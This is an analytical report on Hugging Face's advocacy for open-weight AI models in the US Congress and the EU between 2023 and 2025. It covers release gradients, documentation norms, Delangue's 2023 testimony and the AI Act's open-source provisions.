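# Hugging Face's policy advocacy for open models in Washington and Brussels, 2023 to 2025

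## The company, its policy staff and their norms for releasing and documenting models

Hugging Face is a US and French company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models and training datasets. Between 2023 and 2025 it argued before the US Congress, two US administrations and EU institutions that governments should not restrict a model merely because its developer published it for download. In those years its policy staff also worked out norms for how developers should release models and what they should disclose about them, and the company drew on these norms when it addressed governments.

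Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to build a chatbot app for teenagers. They published the model behind the chatbot and then turned the company into a host for other people's models. By September 2026 more than 18 million people were using it to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In that post, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

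### A business that depends on published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or code. Open-source AI is a stricter label, and its definition is disputed. It also requires a free licence and, on some definitions, the training data or information about it.

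Much of the platform is free, but Hugging Face sells team and enterprise plans, individual PRO accounts, support contracts, storage and services that run models for customers. Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that these sales brought in roughly $150 million a year by the time of the Nvidia deal, and that the company described itself as nearing profitability. Nvidia was paying about 86 times annual revenue, mostly for the platform's position among developers.

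That position rests on models that other organisations choose to publish, so a law that discouraged publication would leave the company with less to host and fewer customers. The company was therefore also defending its revenue when it told governments that open weights were good for the public. The securities filing on the sale warned that government restrictions on AI models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business, as Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reported. Some of its backers have a related interest, because chipmakers gain when more organisations run models on their own hardware. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm joined its last funding round before the sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

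### Solaiman's gradient of release

Irene Solaiman joined Hugging Face in 2022 as head of global policy and became its chief policy officer in 2025. Her policy posts for Hugging Face begin in August 2022 with comments on plans for the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, data and tools. She had come from OpenAI, where she worked on the 2019 release of the language model GPT-2. The editors of Innovators Under 35, a list of young technologists, credit her with leading OpenAI's decision to release the model in phases. OpenAI published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases.

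Solaiman's best-known paper, which Hugging Face funded, generalises from that episode. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access. The examples in the table show how each developer first released its system.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only the samples and claims that the developer chooses to publish | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
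| Staged | Use early or smaller versions while larger ones wait | Watch for misuse and study risks between stages | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type inputs into an interface and look at outputs | Filter content, require accounts, revoke access | Midjourney |
| API (access through the user's own software) | Send queries at scale, sometimes adapt the model | Track users, cap their volume, revoke access | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
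| Downloadable | Run, study and modify the model, given enough hardware | Screen who downloads, set licence terms | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | All of that, plus inspect the training data and code and try to rebuild the model | Set licence terms, publish documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Each step down the table gives outsiders more means to audit a system and leaves its developer fewer means to intervene. OpenAI could cut off GPT-3 users whose queries looked dangerous, but researchers could study only the outputs they received through the interface. Researchers could examine OPT-175B itself, but anyone with the files could also remove its safeguards. BLOOM's release also included its training data and code, so outsiders could look for the source of a bias as well as its effects.

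At several of these levels, a developer can also gate a model by making users request access or accept terms first. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw access later. For downloadable weights, Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because an approved user can share a login or send the files to someone else, but she still counts it as a useful barrier. Hugging Face's 2024 *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments*, submitted to the agency of that name (NTIA) in the US Department of Commerce, is more favorable to gating. It recommends gated repositories as a convenient way to serve legitimate researchers while limiting the spread of weights, and notes that those researchers can sign agreements not to share them. That seems plausible for a specialist research model, but gating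 is a weaker safeguard for a model that many people want, since one breach is enough to spread the weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Two other safeguards still apply after a model is downloaded, though both are limited. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as the developers of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion did, but nobody can monitor what users do on their own machines, and going to court is expensive. Such a licence also disqualifies BLOOM as open source under any definition that requires freedom to use a model for any purpose, even though BLOOM is at the most open end of Solaiman's scale. The hosting platform can also restrict or remove a model. Hugging Face told NTIA that it had taken steps to limit the use of GPT-4chan, a model whose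 training led it to produce harassing text, and of models built to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. Removing a model makes it harder to find but does not recall the copies people already have, and developers can bypass platforms by distributing weights through file-sharing networks, as xAI did with Grok.

The gradient suited the company's lobbying because it makes "open" look too coarse a category to regulate. But Solaiman still saw a role for government, writing that policymakers must mandate safety where it is technically feasible and that regulation could require documentation and audits for high-risk or high-impact releases.

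Solaiman's later work moves from what a developer releases to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill to operate them) and utility (what a system offers a given user, such as the languages it handles). The co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it.

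Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at about $25,000 each, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, the processors alone cost about $300,000. Anyone with a browser can use a closed model that has a free chat window, including people who mean harm and have no technical skill. So published weights may reach fewer people than a closed product.

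This fairly corrects the idea that publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it, but it is weaker as a safety argument. The same paper lists third-party access to Llama at $5 per million input tokens (word fragments), and users can rent processors instead of buying them. It also mentions small versions of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that run on a personal computer. The hardware barrier is highest for the biggest models when they are new, and lower for smaller or older ones. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that the developer can no longer monitor a model once a user runs it locally.

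### Jernite's case for disclosing training data

Yacine Jernite, a co-author of that paper, leads Hugging Face's machine learning and society team. According to Tech Policy Press, he did his doctorate at New York University from 2012 to 2018, then worked at Meta's AI research laboratory in New York until 2020. Much of his work concerns training data, whereas Solaiman focuses on who gets access to models.

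He coordinated data work in BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that built the multilingual language model BLOOM and released it in 2022. The project had to decide who could contribute text in dozens of languages, who would look after it and what the people behind the text could demand. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and Biderman, 2022) proposed an international scheme for managing language data, organised around stakeholders, values and rights. The scheme draws on earlier work on distributed governance, in which no single body controls the whole system.

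BigScience also showed that a project can disclose its training data without putting all of it online. Researchers could apply for access to the corpus by explaining what they wanted it for. A public search tool let people look through the corpus without downloading it, so anyone worried about their personal data could check whether it was there.

Jernite made the general case in an essay, *Training Data Transparency in AI*, which the company's NTIA submission cites repeatedly. Hugging Face argued in the submission that studying a dataset is often the most practical way to learn what a model can do and where it will fail, because toxic content and social biases in the data tend to reappear in the model. With the data, researchers can test whether a model has memorised private text, trace an image generator's ability to make non-consensual intimate images back to its training data, and measure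 what a developer's filters removed. None of this can be done reliably from the weights alone.

One objection to publishing training sets in full is that it can spread the copyrighted work and personal information they contain. Some also contain illegal material. Solaiman adds that the components that help outsiders replicate a model carry a high risk of misuse. Jernite proposes graded disclosure like BigScience's, with documentation for everyone and search or managed access for sensitive content. The company's policy staff were thus asking for more than open weights, and more than many of the platform's own users disclose, since a model can count as open-weight while its training data stays secret. The EU has since made a public summary of training data a legal requirement.

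### Model cards, datasheets and governance cards

Three kinds of document put these ideas into practice. A model card accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, training, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, who later joined Hugging Face, was the first author of the 2019 paper that proposed the format. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents and method of collection. A governance card covers the project behind the model.

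BigCode, an open project that built language models for writing code, produced the first of these governance cards. The card covers who funded the work, the main development choices and the reasons for them, how the project handled cybersecurity risks and personal data, and what it paid the annotators who labelled data. A model card would describe how well the model completes code, and a datasheet would describe the code it was trained on, but neither would normally include the annotators' pay.

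Programmers leave names, email addresses and passwords in their files, so BigCode trained a separate model, StarPII, to find these details and redact them from its training data. StarPII could also be used to collect personal data, and Hugging Face cited it to NTIA as a model that needs different governance from an ordinary release, with access for a narrower group. A governance card is meant to document such decisions, which users could not learn from the finished coding model alone.

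### How complete the documentation is

Hugging Face has presented documentation as a norm that works, and Delangue made it part of his case before Congress in June 2023. Solaiman wrote that the documentation formats had proven successful, since many companies used some version of them voluntarily. In 2024 Hugging Face told NTIA that it encourages documentation for all artifacts and requires it for those with more than 10,000 downloads.

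The largest early test was *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included two of the company's employees. It examined all 74,970 model repositories on the platform as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a model card (the paper also gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts), but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. By 2025, when the platform was much larger, 67.04% of models had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

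But a model card may document very little. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) points out that the platform displays any README file, the text file in which developers traditionally introduce their software, under the label "Model Card". The 1.2 million cards in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* had a median length of about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

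Liang and colleagues also checked what the cards contained, using keywords to detect each standard section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half of the model cards had an evaluation section. Keyword detection will have missed some information under unusual headings, but probably not enough to account for gaps this large. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section was falling. Environmental reporting was rising from almost nothing, but Hugging Face's own model-building tools had automatically inserted about 85% of those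 sections. This suggests that software defaults can get information documented when encouragement does not.

Later studies use different measures, and their findings do not all agree. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually inspected the cards of 500 models and found significant gaps, even in the parts of each section that its checklist treats as mandatory. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reported the most favourable result, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards, compared with 15.4% in the 2022 data. Practice may have improved, but the 100 cards were chosen to span different types of model and cannot represent a platform with millions of models. Even in that sample, about 40% of cards did not list out-of-scope uses.

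Hugging Face had told NTIA that AI systems should come with a bill of materials, a list of components that security teams already use for ordinary software. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated such lists from the platform's repositories and scored 97,940 of them for completeness. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100, and model-card documentation was the weakest of five categories, at 19.51%. Automated scoring may undercount information that developers wrote as free text, but the result is consistent with the 2022 data.

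None of these studies tests the 10,000-download rule directly, because none separates models at that threshold. Liang and colleagues come closest, with a late 2022 experiment on 134 of the platform's 5,000 most downloaded models. All 134 had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The company described its mandate to NTIA more than a year later and may have tightened enforcement in between. Its submission does not specify what a mandatory card must contain, so a few lines of text might satisfy the rule.

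The experiment tested whether better cards benefit developers. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 of the models, and the team compared the change in their weekly downloads with the change for the other 92. In a batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% while the comparison group did not change significantly. In a batch of 26, the new cards made no detectable difference, which the team attributed partly to the Thanksgiving holiday. With samples this small, the commercial benefit of good documentation remains uncertain. Each card took only about 40 minutes to write. An outsider can describe a model from public information in that time, but cannot report the results of tests the developer never ran.

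## Delangue's testimony to the House Science Committee, June 2023

In February 2023 Meta let researchers it had approved download its language model LLaMA. Within days the full model was available to anyone on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of a leak. They accepted that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws, and that a few large companies might otherwise dominate AI. But they complained that Meta had disclosed little about its safety testing, less than OpenAI had for its closed models, and that criminals would have permanent access to LLaMA. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA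 wrote it. VentureBeat quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

Delangue testified before the House Science Committee 16 days later. The hearing's charter listed the opportunities and risks of open-source AI among the main questions (House Science Committee, 2023). The other witnesses were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a large national security practice; Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had run algorithmic accountability at Twitter; Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Shahin Farshchi of the venture capital firm Lux Capital. Lux had led Hugging Face's most recent funding round, so two of the five witnesses had a financial stake in the company. Chairman Frank Lucas mentioned the investment when he introduced Delangue, and no member asked about it, according to the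 official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Science Committee, 2024).

### What Delangue asked for

Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, made his case in three parts, on access, on documentation and safeguards, and on public investment.

Delangue argued that outsiders who can examine models and training data can audit them, reduce their risks and find new uses for them. His best example was watermarking. Researchers at the University of Maryland used Meta's open-weight model OPT to develop a method that makes a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can later detect. Published weights make this research much easier because the method alters the probabilities from which the model picks each word. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the watermark out, so the example is a better argument for open research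 than for open release.

Delangue recommended the documentation formats his staff had promoted, and counted more than 250,000 model cards on the platform. That figure is hard to reconcile with his oral statement, in which he put the number of open models at just over 200,000, though private models may explain the gap. Even so, the large study of the platform from October 2022 had found cards on fewer than half of its models. This part of his testimony had the word "mandates" in its heading, but he did not ask Congress to make any document compulsory.

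Delangue's specific requests were mostly for money and staff. He wanted NIST, the US standards institute, to have more funding and more capacity to write profiles of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which are versions adapted to particular systems such as language models. He supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and wanted it to offer researchers access to AI systems as well as computing power. He also asked for resources for small businesses and startups doing research in the public interest.

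Nobody on the panel opposed this. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also wanted more resources for NIST, and Farshchi urged Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR. The witnesses disagreed over what a developer should have to do before publishing a powerful model, and Delangue proposed no rule on that question.

### "Ethical openness"

Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", but wrote that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful training data from researchers and democratic institutions, and that people can misuse either kind. He called his company's approach "ethical openness", which combines institutional policies such as documentation, technical safeguards such as gating, and community safeguards such as moderation by users. In his oral statement he added staged release and datasets that let people opt in or out.

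Ethical openness still allows a developer to delay a model's release or restrict who gets it, which is close to what the senators had asked Meta about. But most of these measures are voluntary, and some stop working once the model is downloaded. Delangue cited the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion, although users who ran the model themselves could switch it off. Blumenthal and Hawley had cited the same model as an example of abuse because people had used it to make pornographic deepfakes.

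Hugging Face can remove whatever breaks its rules from its own platform, so moderation should work better there. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue about Spaces, Hugging Face's feature for hosting apps that people use in a web browser. She cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing apps undressed a woman in a photo when given a six-word prompt. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of moderating their outputs and none moderated what users typed or uploaded. AI Forensics also set up its own apps, which it did not advertise for sexual content. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and nearly 7% of those sexual requests involved a minor.

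Company policy already prohibited such content. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a gap in developers' use of safeguards and said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. These findings concern one kind of abuse, three years after the hearing, and do not cover gating or documentation. They still weaken the part of Delangue's argument that relied on community moderation, since stopping these apps did not require recalling a leaked file.

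### The Stanford study of compliance with the draft AI Act

The testimony's main evidence was a week-old study by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* It scored ten developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. The researchers found 22 requirements for such developers in the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. They scored each developer from 0 to 4 on 12 requirements that they could assess from public information, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored everything separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the whole team then settled the final scores.

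BLOOM, which Hugging Face had helped build, scored highest, with 36. The table shows six of the ten results, as reported in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023) and The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*.

| Model | Developer | How the study classed its release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience and Hugging Face | Open | 36 |
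| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Restricted or closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Restricted or closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Restricted or closed | 7 |

Delangue slightly overstated these results. He wrote that BigScience was the only provider above 75%, but its score of 36 out of 48 is exactly 75%. He also wrote that "many" providers scored below 25% and named three as examples, but only those three did. In his oral statement, he called BLOOM the model most compliant with "the EU AI Act", which was not yet final. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

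A bigger problem is that the points mostly rewarded disclosure, as the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance* shows. On risks and mitigations, a developer earned one point each for listing the risks, listing the mitigations, describing how well the mitigations worked and justifying any risks left unmitigated. A developer could therefore get full marks for a dangerous model by describing the danger thoroughly. Testing a model against malicious use also earned points, regardless of the results.

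The study left out ten requirements, including some that mattered most to critics of open release. According to its *Methodology*, the team considered five of them too ill-defined to assess before the Act took effect. One would have required developers to build in safeguards against illegal content, and another to achieve appropriate safety and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that their scores understated how hard full compliance would be because they had omitted several of the most substantive requirements.

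Delangue also reported only the part of the comparison that favoured open models. He noted that EleutherAI had scored highest on disclosure, where it received 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources. He did not mention that closed models did better on the deployment requirements, where PaLM 2 received 11 of 12 points. Bommasani and colleagues attributed this to developers losing control of open models once they release them, and suggested that EU policymakers consider stronger deployment requirements for organisations that bring foundation models to market.

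The study does support the narrower claim that an open model can be better documented than its closed competitors and that transparency rules need not hurt open developers. LLaMA scored below both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which suggests that publishing weights is not enough. BLOOM's lead probably owes more to its research project's aim of documenting its work than to its open weights. The team thanked Solaiman and seven others for feedback. Delangue could have mentioned this, though nothing suggests that she influenced the scores.

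A second Stanford assessment, published four months later, was less favorable. The university's transparency index scored BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, at 53 out of 100, just behind Meta's Llama 2. Fortune (2023) reported that BLOOMZ received 0% in the risk and mitigations categories. EleutherAI, which publishes open models itself and so had an interest in the result, replied that the index contained factual errors and was biased against open releases, and put the correct score at 85%. The 32-point difference shows how much such rankings depend on the scoring method.

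### Regulating uses instead of models

Lucas asked Matheny whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI or place broad restrictions on its development. Matheny replied that the government might be unable to foresee how people would use the biggest models, so testing was essential. He suggested that federal contracts with cloud computing companies could require such testing.

Lucas then asked Delangue how Congress could avoid stifling innovation. Delangue said regulation should focus on the domains and uses with the most risk. He compared AI to software, where governments regulate the final uses rather than software in general.

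There is a good argument for regulating how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model can answer a bank's customers or summarise hospital records, and an error does far more damage in the hospital. Agencies that know a sector can set suitable tests for it. Lucas gave the example of the Department of Transportation, which can set performance benchmarks for self-driving cars. A rule on the model would instead bind its developers, who may be volunteers with no idea where it will be used.

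But regulating uses works only if regulators can reach the user. They can oversee a hospital, but a fraudster running LLaMA at home is already breaking the law and trying to avoid detection. Even an honest hospital may struggle to find a flaw that arose when another organisation trained the model, and hundreds of other customers would have to look for the same flaw. The comparison with software is also weak on the point Matheny had just raised. Programmers usually write software to do a known job, while developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it. Delangue did not address this, although Lucas had not asked him to.

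His written testimony also covered models themselves. He wanted documentation for every model and dataset, and NIST guidance for language models as a class. These positions are consistent if voluntary norms cover models and binding law covers uses, which seems to be what he meant. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress knew enough to license large models, but thought a register might let third parties audit them. Chowdhury warned that a burdensome licence would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that only products above a certain scale of impact should need one. Delangue did not comment on either idea.

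### Testing models before release

The sharpest disagreement came when Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could keep basic AI research open without endangering national security. Matheny worried that people might use the largest models to develop cyber or biological weapons or to run disinformation campaigns. He wanted the government to require some red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, before anyone published or open-sourced such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back".

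On keeping open source safe, Delangue added that secrecy slows down the United States more than China, and that he thought this had been happening for several years. He gave no evidence for the comparison. His point was relevant to Babin, who also feared that overregulation would help foreign competitors, but not to Matheny, who had not proposed secrecy. A developer can test a model for a month and then publish it. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-2, and Delangue had listed staged release among his safeguards that morning.

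Delangue could have raised better objections. Testers can miss dangers they don't know to look for, and users can retrain a published model after it has passed. Matheny did not say who would decide what counts as failing, or by what standard. He also gave no evidence that published weights would help an attacker more than closed models and existing tools already did.

The burden on open developers would depend on the thresholds the government set. In his written testimony, Matheny separately proposed that companies report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The parameter threshold would have covered BLOOM, which had 176 billion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training BLOOM on 366 billion tokens took about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,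 roughly 1/250 of the threshold for training runs.

Delangue told the committee that companies mostly used smaller, specialised models. If so, a testing rule confined to the largest models would not have applied to most of his platform. It could still have delayed small models, since developers often build them from larger ones and would have had to wait for those to be tested.

### Lieu's question about copying

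Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said he generally supported open source, then asked how America could lead if "our peer competitors simply copy it".

Delangue answered that open science and open source were the reason America led, and that its lead was shrinking because the field had become less open. When Lieu pointed to the patent system, Delangue cited *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. Lieu said he had no problem with open research but didn't understand how companies would make money if they also gave away the product. He described an immigrant in his district who had designed a much faster chip and who, in Lieu's view, had come to the United States partly because its laws stop people from copying inventions. He said he would like to hear more later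 and moved on to another witness.

Delangue was right that American companies built on published research, including research from their competitors. But Chinese companies could read the same papers, so openness alone cannot explain why the Americans were ahead. He also offered no evidence that growing secrecy had caused the lead to shrink.

He also did not rebut Lieu's distinction between research and products. Published weights give a rival the trained model, whereas a rival with only a paper explaining the method still has to pay for the training. Farshchi had told the committee that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. A company can recover some of that by selling hosting and support, as Hugging Face does, but this mostly helps the host and may not repay whoever trained the model.

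The committee's research subcommittee took up a version of the same question on 8 April 2025, in a hearing on what the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, meant for American technological leadership, according to the R Street Institute. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so by then Americans could copy a Chinese competitor's models too.

### What the government did next

In October 2023, before Congress acted, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework and the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of NAIRR. Both matched requests in Delangue's testimony, and Hugging Face commented on NIST's draft in June 2024. But other witnesses had asked for similar things, and government work on NAIRR had begun well before the hearing, so the match is poor evidence that his testimony influenced the order. The order also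 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Matheny had given the committee, along with the results of their red teaming. It left the publication of model weights unrestricted and ordered a public consultation on the question.

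## The campaign over open source in the EU AI Act

When Delangue spoke to the House committee, the EU was already close to passing a binding law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, made up of national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023. The three institutions reached a deal on a common text that December. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages.

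The Commission's draft mostly regulated finished AI systems with high-risk uses, so someone who published a model had no duties unless the model became part of one. Parliament's text added Article 28b, which put duties on every developer of a foundation model, including those who released the model under a free licence. Parliament exempted other open-source components, but the last sentence of its Article 2(5e) excluded foundation models from that exemption.

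### The coalition paper of July 2023

On 26 July 2023 Hugging Face and five other organisations published a joint response, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The others were Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences; the model developer EleutherAI; the code-hosting platform GitHub; LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets; and Open Future, a European think tank.

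They thought the biggest obstacle in Article 28b was a compulsory quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. They feared that a clause on independent experts would force developers to hire auditors. Developers would also have to log energy use, which only the owner of the computing cluster can measure accurately, and keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers, with no legal entity to keep records that long.

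The coalition wrote that several hundred open models already met Parliament's definition. It also found that, of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic groups and startups, and two to large technology companies. But many GitHub projects are tools rather than trained models, so this count is weak evidence about who trains foundation models. Training BLOOM, the coalition's main example of a large collaborative model, required a French public supercomputer.

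The coalition based its legal argument on the treatment of open-source software. Draft EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability exempted free software supplied outside a commercial transaction and put the duties on the manufacturer that built it into a product. The coalition wanted similar treatment for models. It also pointed out that a manufacturer can usually understand a program by reading its source code, but to understand a model it also needs to know how the developer trained it. This difference weakens the analogy, because a company that builds on a model may be unable to meet its own duties without documentation from the developer.

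The coalition partly accepted this. It proposed that every foundation model on the market or in service should meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold set by a new AI Office. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a post announcing the paper, stressed that the proposal did not seek a full exemption for open-source foundation models. The proposal was not entirely consistent, since its baseline included the clause on independent experts that the coalition had just criticised.

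Hugging Face conceded more in Brussels than Delangue had offered Congress five weeks earlier, when he left documentation voluntary. Binding rules on models were already likely in the EU, and the company agreed to some of them.

### What the final law granted

The table compares the five requests with the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Request | Outcome | What the Act provides |
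|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Partly granted | Recital 103 describes open-source components, but recitals are not binding and the Act's list of definitions omits the term. |
| Keep collaborative development and public hosting outside the Act | Partly granted | Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems, with exceptions. Article 25(4) spares suppliers of open-source tools and components from written agreements with makers of high-risk systems, but does not cover general-purpose models. |
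| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | Partly granted | The office exists, but inside the Commission. Parliament had wanted an independent body. |
| Exempt research, including limited real-world testing | Partly granted | Article 2(6) exempts models made solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts work done before release, but not real-world testing. |
| Scale the duties on foundation models | Granted | Articles 51 to 55 set lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". Articles 53(2) and 54(6) lighten them further for open-source models. |

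On the last request, the Act gave developers of open models more than the coalition had sought. The coalition had accepted requirements for technical documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models on the market, but the Act requires neither for free open-source models below the systemic-risk tier.

More powerful lobbies also wanted lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral, which had published the weights of its first model that September, argued that the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Two months after the deal, Mistral began selling its most capable model without publishing the weights, so openness was never its only reason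 for wanting lighter rules. Because three large governments were pressing for even less regulation, it is hard to say how much the coalition's paper contributed to the result.

It is unclear what Hugging Face spent on EU lobbying or whether it had an entry in the EU Transparency Register. The digital industry as a whole declared €113 million in EU lobbying spending in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Registration is not legally mandatory, as the Green MEP Daniel Freund (2026) has pointed out. Registered organisations declare their own figures, and LobbyFacts, a site that republishes them, warns that they may not have been independently verified. Hugging Face publishes a list of its policy submissions with dates and subjects, but the list does not include budgets or meetings.

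### A non-profit publishes a model

A non-profit that trains a language model and puts the weights online under Apache 2.0, a common free licence, may be releasing what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model probably counts as one if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, according to Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

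The non-profit may still have no duties. The Act does not apply if it made the model solely for scientific research, or if it did not release the model in the course of a commercial activity. Being a non-profit doesn't by itself make a release non-commercial, because the factors in EU product guidance include how regularly an organisation supplies something and with what intentions. Hugging Face's guide calls the boundary "a somewhat open question".

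If the Act applies, the non-profit must meet three conditions to qualify for the open-source exemption. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must not monetise the model, so it cannot charge for access, show advertisements or make users buy support. Under Recital 103, putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation, which matters a great deal to Hugging Face because it runs such a repository.

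The duties then depend on monetisation and on the compute threshold in Article 51. Most of them come from the European Union's *Article 53*.

| Duty | Free and below 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Monetised and below 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
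| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere, Article 54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its capabilities or how widely it is used. In August 2024, only eight models from seven developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were thought to exceed the threshold, according to a Stanford study cited in Hugging Face's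 *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024).

Many well-known open-weight models do not meet the exemption's licence requirement. Hugging Face's guide lists OLMo 2 as exempt and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B as not exempt. Even BLOOM might not qualify, because its licence restricts use. The guidelines reject licences with usage restrictions, but the next paragraph allows specific and proportionate safety restrictions. A developer that followed Hugging Face's advice on responsible licensing could therefore lose the exemption.

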